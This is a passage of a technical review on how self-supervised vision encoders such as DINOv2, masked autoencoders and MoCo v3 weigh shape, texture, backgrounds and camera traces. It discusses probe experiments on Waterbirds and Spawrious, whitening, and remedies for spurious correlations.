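*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested 25 frozen models, including several trained without labels. A linear probe classified each image patch as part of the main object or the background. The researchers trained the probes on natural photographs, then tested them on the same outlines filled with random textures or colours. A probe that relied on the texture of typical objects should fail on these images.

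The last column of the table comes from a further test that replaced the real outlines with random, meaningless shapes. All the models shown are base-sized, and BEiT predicts masked patches.

| Correct patches (%) | Natural photographs | New textures | Random shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 97.9 | 95.9 | 95.0 |
| BEiT, then trained on labels | 97.8 | 92.8 | 89.9 |
| DINO | 97.5 | 93.9 | 95.1 |
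| DINOv2 | 96.2 | 93.3 | 91.8 |
| DINOv3 | 97.3 | 95.7 | 96.3 |
| DeiT III, trained on labels | 97.9 | 94.0 | 94.3 |
| AugReg, trained on labels | 97.2 | 89.8 | 86.5 |
| Rule based only on each region's area | 92.4 | 94.4 | 66.0 |

The models scored well with new textures, but a simple rule that chooses between the regions by area does just as well. The random shapes are stronger evidence, because the researchers chose their sizes and positions to defeat such rules. Most models still did well on them, so they must have used the fact that the background surrounds the object.

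The choice of self-supervised objective made little difference. With new textures, the two masked autoencoders in the study averaged 95.3% and the five DINO models 95.1%, while the six models trained to recognise labelled objects averaged 90.8%. In the paper's statistical tests, masked models did significantly better than the label-trained ones (*p* = 0.030) but did not differ significantly from the DINO family. However, of the eight masked models, only the two masked autoencoders had learned without labels or captions. BEiT and BEiT-3 were later trained on labels, and EVA-02 learned to predict features from CLIP. DeiT III, which was trained on labels, did about as well as DINO, so training on labels does not necessarily produce a poor result.

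An encoder could use shape to separate a cow from the field but use the texture of its hide to identify it as a cow. This may be why a masked autoencoder can be good at finding objects and yet, as Kong, Ma and colleagues found, follow texture in about three quarters of the answers that match either shape or texture.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* comes closer to testing recognition by shape. It uses pairs of images made from the same small patches, arranged to show a different object in each image. Because the local texture is identical, a model can only distinguish the two images by how the patches are arranged. Of the 86 models tested, DINOv2 and two families trained with captions, EVA-CLIP and SigLIP2, were among the best. Supervised models with similar recognition accuracy scored lower, but DINOv2 differs from typical supervised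 models in its training images and augmentations as well as its objective, so the objective may not be the only reason for the gap. Models that did well also tended to rely more on the foreground than the background, so reliance on texture and reliance on background may have a common cause.

A model can encode texture well without relying on it. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) compared a convolutional network, VGG-19, with three transformers: CLIP, DINOv2 and iGPT, which learns by predicting pixels in sequence. They took photographs of textures and made three synthetic versions of each, from crude black-and-white patterns to realistic imitations. A photograph and its more realistic imitations had similar neighbours in the transformers' representations, but not in VGG-19's.

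The researchers also showed 51 people three textures for a fifth of a second and asked which was the odd one out. Texture types that people confused with each other also had similar representations in the transformers, but VGG-19's representations showed no significant correlation with people's judgements. It is premature to credit the transformer architecture for this difference, as De Paolis and colleagues do, because the correlation rests on six pairs of texture types, and VGG-19 was the only convolutional network and the only model trained purely on class labels. DINOv2 was also trained on a far larger image collection than ImageNet.

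### Learning shapes first

Another approach is to train on shape directly. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning*, extracted a silhouette of the main object from each training image and grouped the silhouettes by similarity. They then added a second loss to the ordinary contrastive loss, which pulls an image's representation towards the average of its silhouette's group. A silhouette has no surface pattern, so texture helps little in finding the right group.

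One study trained small convolutional networks on 100 ImageNet classes. The shape-trained network was the only one in the comparison with a shape bias above 50%.

| Linear-probe accuracy (%) | 100 passes | 400 passes |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 61.7 | 77.0 |
| Shape training | 70.2 | 71.8 |
| Shape training for 100 passes, then MoCo v2 | – | 78.0 |

Shape training helped at first but hurt later. The groups initially matched the object classes better and better, but then the match worsened, presumably because many different things have similar outlines. Switching to MoCo v2 after 100 passes avoided this decline and gave slightly better final accuracy than MoCo v2 alone. However, the paper does not show that this network kept a shape bias above 50%.

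The experiment shows that a contrastive encoder can learn to favour shape when its training targets contain no texture. But the silhouettes, like the masks used to replace backgrounds, come from a separate model that has already found the object.

### Augmentation, objective or architecture?

Augmentation is the best-supported explanation for these differences, at least between contrastive and supervised convolutional networks. Hermann and colleagues varied augmentation while keeping the objective and architecture fixed, and this had a much larger effect than replacing labels with SimCLR's loss. Architecture has some influence, as AlexNet shows, but the comparisons that favour transformers also change the training data or method.

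The question is still open for masked autoencoders. Kong and Zhang found that their masked autoencoder had a lower shape bias than MoCo v3 and C-MAE, and they attributed this to its pixel target. But a standard masked autoencoder also trains without the colour augmentation that both other methods use, and its absence could explain the result equally well.

Nobody has compared training with labels, a contrastive loss, self-distillation, pixel prediction and latent prediction using the same architecture and images. Researchers would need to train each method once with crops alone and once with colour changes and blur added. Repeating the comparison with a second architecture would show whether the results depend on the network. They would also need to report shape and texture answers separately, since a ratio could hide that a model had become worse at both.

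The effect of augmentation also depends on the training objective. SimCLR trains an encoder to match two differently coloured views of a cow, so ignoring colour lowers its loss. A masked autoencoder that receives a recoloured cow normally has to reproduce the new colours, so the same augmentation does not train it to ignore colour. A fair comparison would therefore include a masked autoencoder that receives the recoloured photograph and has to restore the original colours.

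## Is the object missing from the features or only outweighed?

Some users may need an encoder that records backgrounds. A land survey needs information about grass, a segmentation system has to label the road and the sky as well as the cars, and Ryali and colleagues found that altering backgrounds in training made encoders worse at classifying scenes. On this argument, a general-purpose encoder should keep everything, and the classifier on top should select what its task requires. If a cow detector failed on a beach, the problem would be in the classifier or its labelled photographs, so the pretraining would not need to change.

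The argument holds only if the features still contain the cow in a usable form and learning the background does no harm. Qiang, Li and colleagues (2022) looked for such harm in *Interventional Contrastive Learning with Meta Semantic Regularizer*. They took COCO photographs with a single labelled object and counted the area inside its bounding box as foreground. They trained SimCLR and BYOL either on full images or on foregrounds, and tested each encoder on both. Each encoder did better on the kind of image it was trained on, so the background helped those trained on full images at test time. Training and testing on foregrounds gave the best results of all. They conclude that backgrounds interfere with training, even though an encoder that has learned them can use them later.

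A simpler explanation for most of this pattern is that each encoder did best on the kind of image it had trained on. Only the better overall results with foregrounds suggest that backgrounds did harm, and foregrounds may also be easier to classify because they contain little besides the object.

Qiang and colleagues suggest that the contrastive loss leads the encoder to favour backgrounds. The loss treats other photographs of cows in the batch as negatives, so it penalises the encoder for representing "cow". Few of those photographs show the same field, so the penalty for representing the field is smaller. This could explain SimCLR's result but not BYOL's, because BYOL showed the same pattern and uses no negatives. Their remedy requires the two views to match under several learned weightings of the features. It brought accuracy on foregrounds close to accuracy on full images, and raised ImageNet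 accuracy by 1.6 points for SimCLR and 1.1 for BYOL.

### Three explanations for the same mistake

Suppose a linear probe classifies a cow on a beach as a boat. The features may contain no information about the cow, or they may contain it in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. Or a weighted sum could extract it, but the background may outweigh it because the probe learned from photographs in which the background also predicted the answer, and put most of its weight there.

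Probes trained on objects with random backgrounds can tell these cases apart. The table gives the expected results on new images with unusual backgrounds.

| What the features contain | Linear probe, ordinary photographs | Linear probe, random backgrounds | Nonlinear probe, random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the object | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The object, but not in linear form | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
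| The object in linear form, outweighed by the background | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |

If the features contain the object but the background outweighs it, better labelled images or a better way of fitting the probe should solve the problem. If the object is missing from the features, the encoder has to change.

A nonlinear probe's success on the features should be compared with that of a probe trained on raw pixels, because a large network with enough labels can identify the cow from pixels too. The comparison should test whether the probe needs fewer labels when it starts from the features.

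Outweighing alone doesn't explain the results of the artificial experiments. Linear probes failed to identify the digit in Tian and colleagues' videos and the small digit in Chen, Luo and Li's experiment, even though the competing feature was no help in predicting either digit. The features may still have encoded the digits nonlinearly, but Wang, Wang and colleagues' reconstructions from watermarked features suggest that SimCLR can lose much of a photograph altogether. Masked autoencoders are more likely to encode objects nonlinearly.

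### Landbirds over water

Waterbirds, the dataset of waterbirds and landbirds that Hamidieh and colleagues also used, is the most common test of outweighing. Its makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of land or water, usually matching the bird to the scene. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, give these numbers of training images:

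| | On land | Over water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,486 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,069 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right for 95% of these images. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and over water, so the same classifier would score 50%.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. A classifier that gets every waterbird on land wrong would have a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Average accuracy can hide such a failure because waterbirds on land make up only about 11% of the test images.

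### Giving every direction the same variance

Holstege and colleagues improve worst-group accuracy by whitening the features before fitting the probe. Let *x* be a feature vector with the average subtracted. The columns of *U* are the principal directions of the training features, and the diagonal matrix Λ lists the variance λ along each. The whitened vector is

$$z = \Lambda^{-1/2}\, U^\top x$$

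Multiplying by *U*ᵀ rotates the features so that they are uncorrelated. Multiplying by Λ^(−1/2) then divides each rotated feature by its standard deviation, so every direction has variance 1.

This matters because training favours probes with small weights. Most probes include a penalty on the squared weights. Even without a penalty, gradient descent on separable classes approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that put every training image at least a fixed distance on the correct side. If *v*ₖ is the change in the probe's score for a step of one standard deviation along direction *k*, the squared size of the weights is

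$$\lVert w \rVert^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

A probe can therefore use a high-variance direction with a small weight. If the background has variance 9 and the bird has variance 1, the background needs only one-ninth the squared weight to have the same effect on the score. Classifying by background is wrong for 240 of the training images, but a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so a probe may be able to fit those exceptions individually using accidental details of each image. It would then classify the training set correctly and fail on new waterbirds on land.

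After whitening, a probe needs weights of the same size to use either the bird or the background, and the bird is the better choice because it predicts the right label for every image. Holstege and colleagues simulated data in which the background was five times as strong as the object and agreed with it in 90% of training examples. They also prove a theorem for cases with more noise features than examples. With the simulation's values, the theorem implies that the object contributes about 0.97 to the size of a whitened probe's score and the background about 0.02.

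On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points compared with using the unmodified features. It beat standardisation, which rescales each feature separately but leaves them correlated, by 23.6 points. Whitening also helped when the researchers fitted the probe to equal numbers of images from all four groups, so balancing the groups had not removed the whole problem.

A whitened probe is still a linear classifier on the original features. Its better score therefore shows that those features already encoded the bird linearly, and that the ordinary probe had given this information too little weight. However, the ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet labels, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on Waterbirds, which may have taught it to represent the difference between the two kinds of bird. They found a similar benefit with a self-supervised DINO encoder, but they had fine-tuned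 that too.

The method assumes that the misleading feature has high variance. On a text task where the misleading cue was the presence of negation words, whitening made no significant difference. Whitening can also magnify noise, because it boosts the weakest directions most. The researchers reduce this risk by correcting the estimated variances.

### Averaging the background away

Background and object would be easy to separate if an encoder added their vectors. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) tested for such additivity by pasting COCO objects onto scene photographs to make 300,000 composites. Let *v*ₐ, *v*_b and *v*_ab be the encoder's vectors for the object, the background and the composite, each scaled to length 1. The additivity score is the cosine similarity between *v*_ab and *v*ₐ + *v*_b.

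Among base-sized transformers, the average score was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, both trained with captions. It was 0.73 for a masked autoencoder and 0.66 for DINOv2. An encoder that ignored the background would score only 0.71 if *v*ₐ and *v*_b were at right angles, so the lower scores do not show that those encoders entangle objects with backgrounds. The caption-trained models may also score higher partly because they produce similar vectors for images of all kinds.

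If the object and background vectors do add, averaging can remove the background. Zaazou and Thomas pasted one object onto *K* random backgrounds and averaged the resulting vectors. The object's part stays the same, while the background part approaches a common average that contains no information about the class. The variance around that average falls as 1/*K*, so using 100 backgrounds reduces the typical deviation by a factor of ten. As *K* grew, the average vector became more similar to CLIP's vector for the object's name and less similar to CLIP's vectors for the names of backgrounds.

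This is good evidence that the frozen encoder had represented the object. But averaging cannot remove the background from a new photograph, which shows its object against only one background. Zaazou and Thomas therefore retrain the encoder to map each composite to its object's average vector. A linear probe on the retrained encoder exceeded 90% worst-group accuracy on a version of Waterbirds whose training set had no exceptions. The retraining images were cut-out birds on random scenes, much like the test images, but the researchers also report that the benefit transfers to real photographs.

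To test how much the frozen encoder contributed, the researchers replaced the average vectors with two random ones, one for each kind of bird. Worst-group accuracy was still 90.2% on synthetic images but fell to 11.7% on real photographs. Making the encoder give the same output for different backgrounds was therefore enough to suppress the background, but the knowledge of birds that carried over to new pictures came from the average vectors.

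### Does DINOv2 fall for the background?

In *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025), Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann fitted linear probes to four frozen, base-sized transformers: CLIP, EVA-02, MoCo v3 and DINOv2. Only the last two learned from images alone. The tests included Waterbirds and Spawrious. In the Spawrious training set, each of four dog breeds always appears in its own setting, such as bulldogs in forests and corgis in deserts. The test set swaps the settings, so a probe that relied only on the setting would get every image wrong.

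| Linear-probe accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | Spawrious | 120 dog breeds | 200 bird species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 95.5 | 78.1 | 88.6 | 90.2 |
| EVA-02 | 90.4 | 50.1 | 82.6 | 84.0 |
| CLIP | 86.0 | 50.4 | 76.9 | 77.5 |
| MoCo v3 | 74.3 | 35.8 | 72.3 | 43.7 |

MoCo v3's results on dogs look like a clear case of the object being outweighed. A linear probe on its features identified 72.3% of dogs among 120 breeds, where guessing would give less than 1%, so the features contain a lot of information about breed. But in Spawrious, when four breeds each came with their own setting, the probe mostly gave the wrong breed. The comparison is imperfect because the 120-breed photographs come from ImageNet, on which MoCo v3 had trained, so those dogs may have been easier for it than the ones in Spawrious.

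In the Spawrious training images, the dog and the setting both predict the label perfectly. A probe trained on these images therefore relies on whichever is more prominent in the features, which in DINOv2 was usually the dog.

To see what each linear probe was learning, Cazenavette and colleagues optimised one synthetic image per class until these images changed the probe's weights in nearly the same direction as the real training images did. The images made with DINOv2 showed recognisable breeds, while those made with MoCo v3 showed mostly forests, deserts and snow.

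*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* supports the favourable result for DINOv2. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) planned to use Waterbirds to test a method for removing misleading correlations. They dropped the dataset because DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised transformer "do not seem to catch the spurious correlation in the first place", though they give no figures for this.

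DINOv2's 95.5% is an average, so accuracy could still be low in one group. If all the errors were on waterbirds on land, accuracy in that group would be only about 59%. The evidence on SigLIP is more mixed. Zaazou and Thomas found a worst-group accuracy of 50.9% for its successor, SigLIP 2, when they assigned each image to the class whose written description matched it best. This method uses no Waterbirds training images, so the errors cannot come from a probe that learned the correlation from them. They may instead come from associations that SigLIP 2 learned from captioned photographs, or from descriptions that fit the two classes poorly.

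### Larger models and better data

DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on far larger, curated image collections than the original DINO. Both do well with trained classifiers, but in one test without a trained classifier, objects stood out less in their features than in DINO's. Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, divided each photograph's patches into two groups by feature similarity and drew a box around the group more likely to be the object. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with a labelled object's box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. The first column of the table gives a score for responses to random noise, and the last gives accuracy after the researchers' correction.

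| | Noise score | Boxes correct (%) | After correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, small | 0.24 | 68.5 | – |
| DINO, base | 0.20 | 68.7 | – |
| DINOv2, small | 0.75 | 40.7 | 63.4 |
| DINOv2, base | 0.75 | 47.7 | 65.4 |
| DINOv2, large | 0.78 | 46.4 | 65.5 |
| DINOv3, small | 0.95 | 39.6 | 65.4 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.96 | 42.5 | 68.1 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.96 | 39.9 | 63.2 |

Both newer families did much worse than DINO, and the large models did slightly worse than the base ones. Lin and colleagues traced the problem to a few directions in the features that are active even when the input is only noise. The patterns they found were gradients, grids and smooth waves rather than objects, but they compare the effect to pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces in clouds.

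To calculate the noise score, they give the encoder eight images of random pixels. *R*ᵢ lists the patch features for image *i*, with their average subtracted. The score is

$$\kappa = \frac{\left\langle \tfrac14\sum_{i=1}^{4} R_i,\; \tfrac14\sum_{i=5}^{8} R_i \right\rangle}{\tfrac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}\lVert R_i\rVert^2}$$

The top line compares the average response to four of the images with the average response to the other four, so it can be large only if a pattern recurs regardless of the noise. A score of 1 means the encoder responds identically to all noise, and 0 means no pattern recurs. The score does not measure how often a model mistakes noise for an object, or how much it relies on backgrounds.

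On ordinary photographs, 2% of the directions in the base-sized DINOv3 hold 65% of the variance among patches. These directions dominate any comparison that weights all directions equally, so patches look alike because they share the recurring pattern rather than because they belong to the same object. The correction shrinks the variance along these directions to the level typical of the rest. It is reversible and requires no training, so information about the objects must already have been in the features. A linear probe on DINOv3 reached 77.2% on ImageNet both with and without the correction, presumably because a trained probe can adjust the weights of the directions.

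Whitening every direction made the boxes worse for four of the six DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, although whitening had improved the Waterbirds probes. Variance alone evidently does not show whether a feature is a nuisance.

Of 24 self-supervised models, the four trained only to match whole images had noise scores between 0.08 and 0.24, while the twenty trained with a target for each patch scored between 0.48 and 0.96. Scores were high whether the target was pixels, as in a masked autoencoder (0.67), or features, as in I-JEPA (0.54). Lin and colleagues then trained two small transformers that differed only in whether the loss included masked patch prediction. The one with patch prediction had a much higher noise score and was worse at finding objects. They suggest that predicting hidden patches gives the encoder strong priors about what patches contain, and that these priors appear even when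 the image provides no evidence for them.

A model can have a lower noise score than another yet rely more on backgrounds. MoCo v3 had the lowest noise score, 0.08, but did worst on Spawrious, where DINOv2 did best. This can happen because the noise score comes from individual patches, whereas a classification probe normally uses a summary of the whole image.

### Features that reveal the camera

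An encoder can also record a nuisance factor that people cannot see. Cameras and image-compression software leave faint traces in the pixels, and Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, found that linear classifiers could recover camera and compression details from the features of widely used encoders. To test whether the traces interfere with recognition, they classified ImageNet photographs by their nearest neighbours twice, first when only images of the correct class shared a photograph's compression settings, and then when only images of the wrong classes did. An encoder that ignored compression would be equally accurate both times.

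The researchers attribute the interference to correlations in the training data. Photographs of football tend to be taken with longer lenses than photographs of plots of land, for example, so the lens is a clue to the subject. To test this, they recompressed ImageNet, varying how reliably each class was paired with one of 22 compression settings. The more reliable the pairing, the more compression interfered with recognition in networks trained on the labels. Those networks also became better at identifying the make of camera, which the researchers had not manipulated. In a similar experiment with captioned photographs, stronger links between camera settings and subjects also increased the interference.

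More data did not solve the problem. Compression settings and classes are more strongly associated in ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, than in the usual 1,000-class version (0.067 versus 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1). Networks of four designs were all more sensitive to compression traces when trained on the larger set.

DINO and DINOv2 were less sensitive to the traces than encoders trained on labels or captions, but still somewhat sensitive. Stojnić and colleagues explain that self-supervised models have no labels that the traces could correlate with, but two views of one photograph always come from the same camera, so the traces still help to match them. Grass that appears in both views helps in the same way. However, augmentation may explain much of the difference in sensitivity between training objectives. Adding colour changes, blur and greyscale conversion, all of which DINOv2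 uses, greatly reduced the sensitivity of a network trained on labels.

The camera traces also seem to outweigh information about objects without replacing it. The researchers trained a single linear layer to hide the compression settings while keeping the features close to the originals. This reduced the interference in all the encoders they tried, and recognition stayed the same or improved slightly. It also helped separate two classes that had been almost completely mixed in a network trained on images whose class was perfectly linked to their compression.

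### An experiment to decide between the two

Most of the evidence from large pretrained encoders suggests that the object is only outweighed, but it comes from different models and tests, and often from encoders that also learned from labels or captions. A direct test would freeze several self-supervised encoders and fit the probes described above to the same objects, once with their usual backgrounds and once with random ones. Researchers could start with Spawrious. If a linear probe on MoCo v3 recognised the four breeds when fitted with random backgrounds, the features would already contain enough information to distinguish them. If it failed, researchers could try a nonlinear probe and compare it with the same probe trained on raw pixels and on an untrained encoder's features.

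The test should also vary the number of labels. With thousands of examples per class, a probe can find even a faint feature, so an object that is nearly lost could look as if it were only outweighed. If a probe on one encoder needs a hundred times as many labels as a probe on another to reach the same accuracy, the object is much harder to use from the first encoder's features.

Object size also matters. The pictures in Spawrious and ImageNet mostly show one prominent object. Lin and colleagues' correction also worked on COCO scenes, where it raised the share of correct boxes from 27.0% to 58.7% for the base-sized DINOv3. However, a box counts as correct if it matches any labelled object, which favours large objects. If mismatched crops cause encoders to lose objects, the loss should be greatest for small objects near the edge of a scene. Probes trained on random backgrounds should then recognise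 those objects less accurately with a contrastive encoder than with a supervised encoder of the same design trained on the same scenes.
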